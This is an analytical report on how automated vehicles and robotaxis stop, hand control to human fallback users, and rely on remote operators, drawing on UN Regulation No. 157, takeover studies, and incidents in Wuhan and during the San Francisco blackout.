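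SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand during the blackout, and that first responders directly handled at least two of them. By that count, emergency crews did only a small part of the recovery work, but they did it on a night when a third of the city had no power and they were needed elsewhere. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. An operator that does not pay for this help has less reason to hire enough crews of its own.

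Underestimating recovery time can also lead to the wrong choice of stopping place. In the earlier lay-by example, a company that expects its crew within five minutes should let a damaged car drive on only if doing so is less than 2.8 times as dangerous per second as standing in the lane. If the crew needs 30 minutes, as long as the officer took on Interstate 280, the threshold is nearly 17 (1,800/108). If driving on is between 2.8 and 17 times as dangerous, the company's cars would stop in the lane when they should have continued to the lay-by.

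### More than 100 cars at once

Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about robotaxis blocking the roads. The vehicles belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the authorities sent traffic and transport officers to the scene, along with company staff. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters. Hart, of The Verge, puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 500, so roughly a fifth of it may have stopped.

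*Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (TechNode, 2026) reports that some of the cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The cars were stationary and stable, so these stops would probably meet the usual definition of a minimal risk condition, even though they were in some of the most dangerous places available. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" in their preliminary findings but gave no further detail. The investigation was still open on 1 April, so it was unclear whether the fault had also disabled the functions the cars needed to leave their lanes.

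Passengers' accounts give the best indication of how long the disruption lasted. In Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), one said he was stuck for nearly two hours. Another read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to AP. Nobody came, so he pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out by himself. Police said passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to do so. Their reluctance is understandable on an elevated road, where leaving the car means walking among moving traffic.

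Police reported no injuries. Hart mentions at least one accident in the congestion, and Particle's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Across Wuhan After System Malfunction, Police Say*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, reports at least one collision as drivers braked or swerved to avoid the stopped cars. Physical harm was slight for an event of this size. Luck may have played a part, because a single driver who noticed a stopped taxi too late on an elevated road could have caused injuries.

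A common-cause failure like this one also undermines the other premises. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each needs 12 minutes to reach a stopped car and move it. If 100 cars stop on different days, each blocks its lane for 12 minutes, for a total of 1,200 minutes. If all 100 stop at once, the crews need ten rounds to clear them. The last cars block their lanes for two hours and the average car for 66 minutes, so the total is 6,600 minutes, or five and a half times as much. The resulting traffic jams would slow the crews and raise the total further.

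When an individual car chooses where to stop, it cannot account for many others stopping at the same time. It may judge that a short wait in the lane is acceptable, and be right if it is the only car stopped. The operator can plan for many cars stopping at once, for example by installing new software on a few vehicles at a time or by ensuring that cars can still reach the roadside when a shared service fails. The Stanford CIS commentary calls for planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and obstructed roads, and that involves local officials.

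### Stops weighed against crashes avoided

Operators reply that people should judge these incidents against a fleet's whole record. After the October 2023 crash, Cruise's chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", as Koopman recounts, and cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), has since defended automated vehicles more generally. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says that regulators and the public should rely on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he also complains that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving.

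The strongest evidence for this reply is the study by Teoh and colleagues. Its main difficulty was that companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers took the reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

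Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 68% lower, though with only 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the true reduction. Crashes that caused injuries were 81% less frequent.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. IIHS notes that many drivers do not report crashes even when they should, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample was small.

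This is good evidence that Waymo's cars prevent crashes, and 139 fewer crashes would outweigh a good many blocked lanes. But the study does not count blocked lanes, so it cannot show how many there were. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion article, makes the same point about obstructed emergency responders and adds that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with them. The ambulance's 40-minute wait in San Francisco would not appear in crash statistics. If two other cars collide while swerving around a stationary taxi, the statistics might not record the taxi as involved.

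The comparison also covers only one company. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for Cruise, which had 50 of the reportable crashes. The data end in 2024, before the Interstate 280 fire, the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage. A count of crashes gives little weight to what a car does afterwards, since the Cruise collision would count as one crash even if the car had not dragged the victim.

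Average crash rates are also less informative about rare, fleet-wide failures than about ordinary crashes. Fifty million miles provide many separate opportunities for an ordinary crash, but far fewer for a fault that stops every car in a city at once, because it would affect all the cars together. Even if a fleet has had an excellent crash rate for four years, one faulty update could cause an event like the one in Wuhan.

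Even a complete tally would show only whether the public is better off with robotaxis than without them. It would not show that a particular way of stopping is acceptable, because companies can reduce the harms without losing the benefits. Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making its car wait, and Waymo could hire more recovery crews without making its cars worse at avoiding collisions. For a safety engineer, the relevant comparison is between the present stopping behaviour and the best practicable alternative. That requires data on how often robotaxis stop in traffic, where, and for how long, along with equivalent data for human drivers, who also break down and block ambulances. In 2023 the California regulator asked for the number of unexpected stops, and in 2026 San Francisco's supervisors were still asking Waymo how long they lasted.

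## Handing control to a person in the vehicle

A car with a failing automated driving system does not have to stop in traffic if someone on board can drive it. Level 3 systems depend on such a person, called the fallback user. The system issues a takeover request, and the fallback user, who may have been watching a film, resumes driving.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of relying on a person to take over from automation. Designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand loses the skill to do so, and one who has only been monitoring it knows less about its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift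 to get a feel for the process, whereas a fallback user on a motorway may get ten seconds. A driver needs less time because a road is much quicker to take in than a chemical plant, but both have to work out what is going on before they can act.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. A Level 3 system avoids this problem because nobody has to watch the road, but the system has to detect every situation in which it needs help. The person then has to be present and awake, notice the request, understand the situation and be driving competently before time runs out.

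Few private cars in 2026 have a feature that puts anyone in this position. The main ones in Europe are the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS. If Mercedes-Benz follows BMW in dropping the feature, only the two makers' older cars will have it.

### Ten seconds to respond

The most detailed rules for the handover are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with an original limit of 60 km/h, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the system as "in primary control of the vehicle" while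 it drives.

The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. The following table shows what happens if nobody responds and the car stays at 130 km/h until it brakes.

| Seconds after the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | A visual signal, with a sound or vibration, tells the person to take over, and the car's screens stop showing films or other entertainment |
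| 4 at the latest | 144 m | The warning escalates and must now include something the person can feel |
| 10 at the earliest | 361 m | The car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights |
| 19 | 524 m | The car comes to rest |

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres (v²/2b). From 60 km/h, the whole sequence takes about 14 seconds and 201 metres.

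Some events are known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. The request to take over must then come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds, which at a steady 130 km/h means at least 524 metres before it. Other events, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, are likely to happen eventually but are not known in advance, so the request must come as soon as the system detects them.

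A person who takes over after ten seconds may be too late to help. A car approved for 130 km/h needs sensors with a range of at least 150 metres, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. If the sensors first detect a stationary lorry at that range, the car would hit it well before the ten seconds were up. The system therefore has to brake by itself, and 150 metres is only just enough. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which leaves about half a second to recognise the lorry and apply the brakes. If the car has to brake harder than that, the regulation treats it as an emergency manoeuvre, and the system may delay the handover until the danger has passed. A full ten-second handover is therefore possible only if the system can manage alone for that long, and the regulation requires it to keep driving throughout.

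Severe failures are an exception. If the car loses its power supply, its brakes or the pressure in a tyre, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². The regulation defines severe vehicle failures as ones that would also affect manual driving, so a person who takes over at that moment gets a car that handles worse than usual.

### Is the person available?

The system checks on the person long before it asks them to take over. If they leave the seat for more than a second or unfasten the seat belt, it must issue a takeover request. It must also have at least two separate signs from the past 30 seconds that the person is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Without them, it immediately gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

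If someone falls asleep just after giving both signs, and the monitoring detects nothing until those signs expire, the car could drive for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and another ten before it starts to brake. After nine seconds of braking, it would stop 64 seconds and 2.1 kilometres from the moment the person fell asleep. The rules permit a longer delay, because the car may wait more than ten seconds after the request and may brake more gently. A camera that detects closed eyes should shorten the first 30 seconds considerably. The delay does no harm while the system is working, but if a fault occurs in that minute, the person may sleep through the request, and the car has to stop itself with whatever equipment still works.

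Someone absorbed in a book can pass this availability check, so the regulation sets a stricter check for the transfer. A person counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or directing their head movements mainly towards the driving task.

UN Regulation No. 185, the wider rule for automated driving systems that is not yet in force, also uses gaze as a criterion. A GlobalAutoRegs summary gives the target as the "driving task relevant area", which could be the lane ahead, a side road or a mirror. The regulation relies on both the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer should therefore learn if real owners respond more slowly than its test drivers did.

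Gaze monitoring is also spreading to cars without automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that WP.29 voted 35 to none to adopt Regulation No. 183, which covers systems that warn drivers who look away from the driving task for too long. The regulation builds on EU rules that, according to a Council of the EU document, require the monitoring to work by day and night. The equipment for checking a fallback user's gaze is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

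A camera can measure where the eyes point, but a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else. In its regulation on driver assistance, UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". TRL's *Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS* discusses a driver who is "available, ready, able and willing". Seat sensors and cameras give good evidence that a person is available and some evidence that they are ready. They give little evidence that the person is able, since their skills may have faded after months of automated driving, or willing, since they may want to finish a message first.

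### Taking hold of the wheel

After the system issues a takeover request, the person can take control by holding the steering wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive. They can also take control by steering with enough force to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system must also have an off switch that is protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

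The emphasis is on the wheel because the system is steering until the transfer. If somebody brakes in alarm with no hands on the wheel, the car slows as they demand, but the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. If braking alone switched the system off, a startled person could leave the car with nobody steering.

The system may also weaken or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. This would help if a person woke suddenly and pulled the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. It would do harm if the system had overlooked an obstacle ahead and resisted the person's attempt to avoid it. The safeguard is therefore only as reliable as the system's perception of the road, and poor perception may be why the system asked the person to take over.

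### How quickly people respond

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the person's first measurable response, such as touching the wheel or pressing a pedal. The broadest summary of the older work is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. These means averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

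People responded faster when the situation was more urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, which supports the UN requirement for both kinds of warning. Holding a device such as a phone slowed them down. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens, but this doesn't affect a phone, which the person has to put down before using both hands.

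Ten seconds is well above the 2.7-second average, but that figure describes averages of groups, and a safety engineer needs to know how many individuals take longer than the car allows. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times also had a wider spread, so slow responses become disproportionately common as the average rises. To illustrate, we can model takeover times with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and an assumed spread parameter of 0.5. If half of all people respond within three seconds, about 0.8% take longer than ten. If half respond within six seconds, about 15% do, so in this example doubling the typical time makes a missed deadline 19 times as likely.

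Differences in urgency also make the comparison harder. In many experiments, an obstacle was already close when the request came, so participants had to react quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when participants had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. Under the UN timetable, a car travelling at 130 km/h could already have stopped by then.

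These slow participants may have been able to respond sooner, since nothing required them to hurry. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguished between being able to take over and being motivated to do so. Escalating the warning after four seconds should help motivate a person to respond, but it cannot shorten the time they need to understand the traffic around them.

### From touching the controls to driving well

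Most takeover studies stop timing when the driver puts a hand on the wheel, but the driver may not yet be able to steer safely through traffic. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner, but their driving was generally worse. A short takeover time can therefore reflect a rushed decision, and a carmaker that reported only the time would make the more dangerous handover look better.

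Merat, Jamson and colleagues followed drivers for longer after a handover in *Transition to manual* (2014), another simulator study. The drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. A car can stay in its lane while the steering is unstable, and most people could probably follow a straight, empty road at once. Unstable steering matters more if roadworks prompted the handover, because narrow lanes leave less room for error just when the driver has the least control.

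The UN timetable has no stage that tests whether the person knows what is happening around the car, such as a motorcycle approaching from behind. The system's responsibility ends when the person takes over attentively. To make the task easier, the system may reduce speed during the ten seconds before it hands over. Braking gently at 1 m/s² for all ten seconds would slow a car from 130 km/h to 94 km/h. This would give the person more time for every decision, but on a fast road it would also bring the traffic behind closer.

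Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can safely stage an emergency and repeat it exactly. Participants know that a collision cannot hurt them, which may make them slower or more careless. They also expect something to happen within the hour, unlike an owner who has used the system every day for a year without an urgent request. People respond faster once they have experienced a takeover, so experiments with several requests per session may well overstate how ready that owner would be.

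Tests on public roads have the opposite limitation. The traffic and the risk are real, but researchers cannot ethically put an unsuspecting participant on course for a collision, so these tests mostly cover calm handovers. Test tracks fall in between, with a real car and a soft obstacle. Together, results from the three settings support the conclusion that most alert people can take back the controls within ten seconds. The evidence is much weaker that an owner who has not driven much by hand lately will drive well in an emergency.

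### When no request comes

All of these figures start from a takeover request. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake without detecting it, so it never issues a request. It might follow an old lane marking through roadworks, or classify a stationary vehicle as part of the roadside.

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, and the system begins to steer it sideways at 0.5 m/s. The car reaches the lane marking, 0.9 metres away, in 1.8 seconds. The average takeover time in the meta-analysis was longer than that, even though most participants had an alarm. A person reading a message gets no alarm and may notice nothing until the wheels run over the marking.

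Someone who is watching the road is more likely to take over in time, but may still fail to. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 participants supervise a car on a test track. The car steered and kept its distance reliably until it failed to react to a car or bag in its path. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

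The drivers who crashed could see the hazard but apparently expected the car to deal with it. All of them would have passed a readiness check based on gaze, which is a serious problem for such checks. A driver can notice a hazard without understanding that nobody else will respond to it. The experiment used a reliable system and a single surprise, so 28% is not the crash rate to expect on the road, but it is far too high to treat an attentive person as a dependable safeguard.

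Handing over control is harder still at Level 3, because the person is allowed to look away. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. SAE International's example of the car that steers against a faulty brake shows how this could happen on the road. If such a car relied on a fallback user and did not report the fault, the person would feel nothing unusual until they took the wheel and the car pulled to the left.

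The car itself therefore has to protect against silent failures. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check itself continuously for faults and for any loss of sensor range. It also states that a single perception error that occurs without a broken component should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate how its design prevents this. One way to prevent it is to compare camera and radar data, as long as the two sensors do not make the same mistake.

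A simple model shows why detection matters more than the person's reaction. Let c be the detection coverage, h the chance that the person fails to take over properly after a request, m the chance that the minimal risk manoeuvre then ends in harm, and q the chance that an undetected fault does harm. The chance of harm per dangerous fault is:

c × h × m + (1 − c) × q

The formula leaves out harm during successful takeovers. Suppose coverage is 99%, the person fails to take over one time in 20, the automatic stop that follows does harm one time in 100, and half of all undetected faults do harm. The first term, for failed takeovers, is then about 0.0005, and the second, for undetected faults, is 0.005. Eliminating the person's failures would reduce the total by only 9%, while raising coverage to 99.9% would reduce it by more than 80%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever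 the automatic stop works well and undetected faults are dangerous. Better warnings and stricter monitoring of the person affect only the smaller term.

### Knowing who is driving

When the system fails silently, the person does not know that it needs intervention. They can also be wrong about who is driving. They may believe the system is on after accidentally switching it off, or believe they have control while the system is still steering.

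Regulation No. 157 requires several signals meant to prevent this. While the system drives, the display shows a steering wheel or vehicle with "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol, along with an indicator the person can see in their peripheral vision. The indicator changes when a takeover request begins. Switching the system off changes the display again and triggers a sound, unless a preceding takeover request already included one.

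The car also has to record each activation, deactivation and takeover request, together with the reason. The time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres, but the record must keep events in the right order. Investigators can therefore establish whether the person took over before a crash. The order of events alone is a poor basis for assigning blame, however, because a person who took control half a second before the impact was driving when the car crashed but could hardly have prevented it.

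Confusion is more likely in a car that offers both automated driving and driver assistance. On a motorway, the two can feel almost identical because the car steers and keeps its distance in both, but only automated driving allows the person to look away. UNECE's regulation on driver assistance warns that the better such a system works, the less closely drivers will supervise it, and that some may even mistake it for fully automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council argues in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that assisted driving "promotes" distraction and therefore needs monitoring. Its later article, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), criticises a UN working party's decision in January to permit assistance features that the rules had previously restricted.

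### Handing over to assisted driving

Regulation No. 157 prevents one form of this confusion by barring any other function from automatically taking over continuous steering or speed control when the automated system switches off. The car may reduce its steering support gradually while the person gets used to steering, and emergency braking and stability control stay on, but otherwise the person has to drive.

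In December 2025, while experts were still drafting Regulation No. 185, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing an automated driving system to fall back to assisted driving, according to a GlobalAutoRegs document list. The person would become responsible for the driving but would not have to do all of it by hand.

The results on steering give some support to having the car keep itself in the lane while a person takes over. If people need more than half a minute to steer steadily, they would not have to do the part of the task they do worst during that time. They could use it to check the mirrors and find out why the handover was requested. The handover would also be less abrupt, so a tired person would be less likely to grab the wheel and swerve.

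The person would take on responsibility without any clear physical sign of it. The car would keep steering exactly as before, so someone who looked up briefly when the request sounded could return to their phone, believing that nothing had changed. They would also go from not needing to watch the road to having to watch it constantly, a task Bainbridge considered people unsuited to. The track experiment by Victor and colleagues shows what can happen when a supervisor trusts the car to respond.

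Whether the car should keep assisting during a handover depends on the reason for the handover. At a planned motorway exit, with every sensor working and the person watching the road, continued assistance could make the change easier. The car should then require a deliberate confirmation, because touching the wheel could mean either "I am driving" or "I am supervising". If the request follows a sensor failure, the assistance may depend on the failed sensor. The person would then be supervising a system that could steer out of the lane without warning, when they are least prepared to correct it.

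## Help and control from remote operators

A driverless taxi has no fallback user on board, so anyone who helps it has to do so remotely. A remote assistant only gives advice, while a remote driver controls the car's motion. Delayed video can do much more harm in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the car depends on the driver from moment to moment.

In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six said that their staff do not drive the vehicles, while the seventh, Tesla, said that its staff may do so as a last resort.

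### One request, from car to operator and back

When a Waymo car comes to an unusual road closure, its driving system sends a request to a pool of remote assistance agents, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Software assigns the request to an available agent who is certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, then answers the question or proposes a path. The driving system compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it, and continued once the road was clear. The agent then returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

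An exchange between a Waymo vehicle and a remote agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent spends most of that time looking and answering, and sending the data takes little of it. Waymo gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If an exchange takes ten seconds, using an agent abroad instead of one in America adds 0.2 seconds over both directions, or 2%.

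Companies differ in what the vehicle does while it waits. Waymo says its driving system stays in control and usually resolves the question before an agent answers. Motional's cars make a safe manoeuvre first, such as a controlled stop, and most of their exchanges with staff happen while the car is stopped or moving very slowly. Aurora (2026) requires its driverless trucks to remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

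If the link drops, Motional's car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and Nuro's comes to a safe state automatically. Waymo says that its cars can drive on until they find an appropriate place to pull over. All three responses are to a fault that the car can detect. An unanswered request for help is harder to handle, because the connection may be working while every agent is busy. Unless the designers have set a time limit, the car can go on waiting in the middle of a junction.

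### Waymo's advisers and Tesla's remote drivers

Waymo and Tesla have drawn the line between advice and control in different places.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of remote staff | Advice when the driving system requests it | Advice when the driving system or a rider requests help, plus commands such as a short nudge forwards or backwards |
| Direct control | None, according to Waymo, but a special tool can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph | Temporary control at up to 10 mph |
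| Staff on duty | About 70, for some 3,000 cars | No figure given |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| One-way delay | About 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad | No figure given |

Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars for each agent on duty. This is possible because the agents do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

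A Tesla operator may take control only after every other option has failed. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph, and Tesla also says that remote driving must begin from a standstill. Software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands, and the operator must pass a hardware-based identity check. Tesla says it allows remote driving because it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or recovery crew. This could save a lot of time. A car moving at 10 mph covers 100 metres in about 22 seconds, while the Waymo car on Interstate 280 waited about 30 minutes for a police officer to drive it away.

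Waymo's creeping tool serves a similar purpose. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not class this as remote driving, and says nobody has used the tool outside training. But it comes close to remote driving, because the agent would decide when the car moves and in what direction.

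The letters contain very little evidence on crashes. Markey asked each company to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, and Aurora replied only that its staff do not operate the trucks. Tesla, the one company that allows remote driving on the road, did not address the question. Its speed limits on remote driving should make a serious crash less likely, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the number of remote-driving sessions and their outcomes.

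### Delay, and what the operator understands

A remote driver sees every hazard late, and the car then receives the driver's response late. Assume a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 m/s². The distance the car needs to stop is:

v × (0.3 + 1.0) + v²/2b

Here v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), the car stops in about 8.3 metres, including 1.3 metres travelled during the transmission delay. At 50 km/h, it needs about 42 metres, including 4.2 metres during the delay. Tesla's speed limit therefore improves safety more than a somewhat faster connection would.

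Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' replies, cites a 2019 driving-simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The delays vary widely:

- May Mobility typically has 100 to 140 milliseconds, but 500 in the worst case.
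- Nuro reports 200 milliseconds.
- Zoox gives a worst case of 333 milliseconds.
- Motional's data take 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, but only 80 to return to the car, probably because video contains much more data than a command.

People can adapt to a delay if the task allows them to pause. In "Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay" (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell had people operate a mechanical arm with delays of one to about three seconds. Participants made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made the next one, which was slow but accurate. Tesla's nudge command suits this strategy because it moves the car a short distance and the operator can then look again. The strategy works beside a kerb, but in moving traffic the scene changes during every pause.

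Remote assistance avoids most of the problem of delay, but the operator still has to understand a scene that they have only just joined. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness, which includes noticing what is there, grasping what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in "The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation", gave people a car navigation task with varying amounts of automated help. When the help failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and had understood the situation less well. The results suggest that somebody who joins late needs time to catch up, even with a perfect connection. They don't provide an error rate for robotaxi staff, because the task did not involve driving a real car remotely.

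A remote operator at Zoox can see what the driving system detects and what it intends to do, which should make a poor plan easier to spot. Waymo keeps exchanges with its remote agents short, partly to limit fatigue, but this also gives the agents less time to notice what a question leaves out. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

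### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout of 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The following timeline combines Waymo's (2026) reply to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
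| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car in the way of further units |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
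| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck cars |

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo introduced this precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the method had worked in smaller outages, but in a larger one the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some stood at junctions until an agent was free.

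Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by queuing behind other vehicles, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an agent.

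The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city's records also show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, twice as many as Waymo knew of.

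Dispatchers called Waymo's overloaded hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. They had needed five calls and 38 minutes to report a similar problem earlier, on 8 June 2025, and Waymo acted then only after the mayor sent a text message.

Overload may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, an apparent repost of a press article, quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly blamed the delays on the effect on "local connectivity". In its later reply to the CPUC, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. Soon after the event, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also raised the possibility that the cars may have rejected the advice they received,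 or that the company may have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports the queue explanation, but outsiders cannot check that account because the CPUC holds the detailed stoppage data in confidence.

Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Smith criticises the design itself. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition by itself. The cars' behaviour at the dark junctions fits that description, although Waymo classes its system as Level 4.

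Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its vehicles in the city had completed every ride that day. Those vehicles had a person at the wheel and only driver assistance, so the completed rides show that a human driver can get across a dark junction but are little evidence of how Tesla's driverless cars would have performed.

Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights, so it can react earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Both changes address blackouts, but an earthquake could also block roads and cut communications, causing problems that a blackout marker does not cover. At the March 2026 hearing, the city's supervisors doubted that the changes were sufficient, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

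### When requests arrive faster than answers

A shortage of remote operators can quickly strand cars. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If 35 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After ten minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one waits 150/20, or 7.5 minutes.

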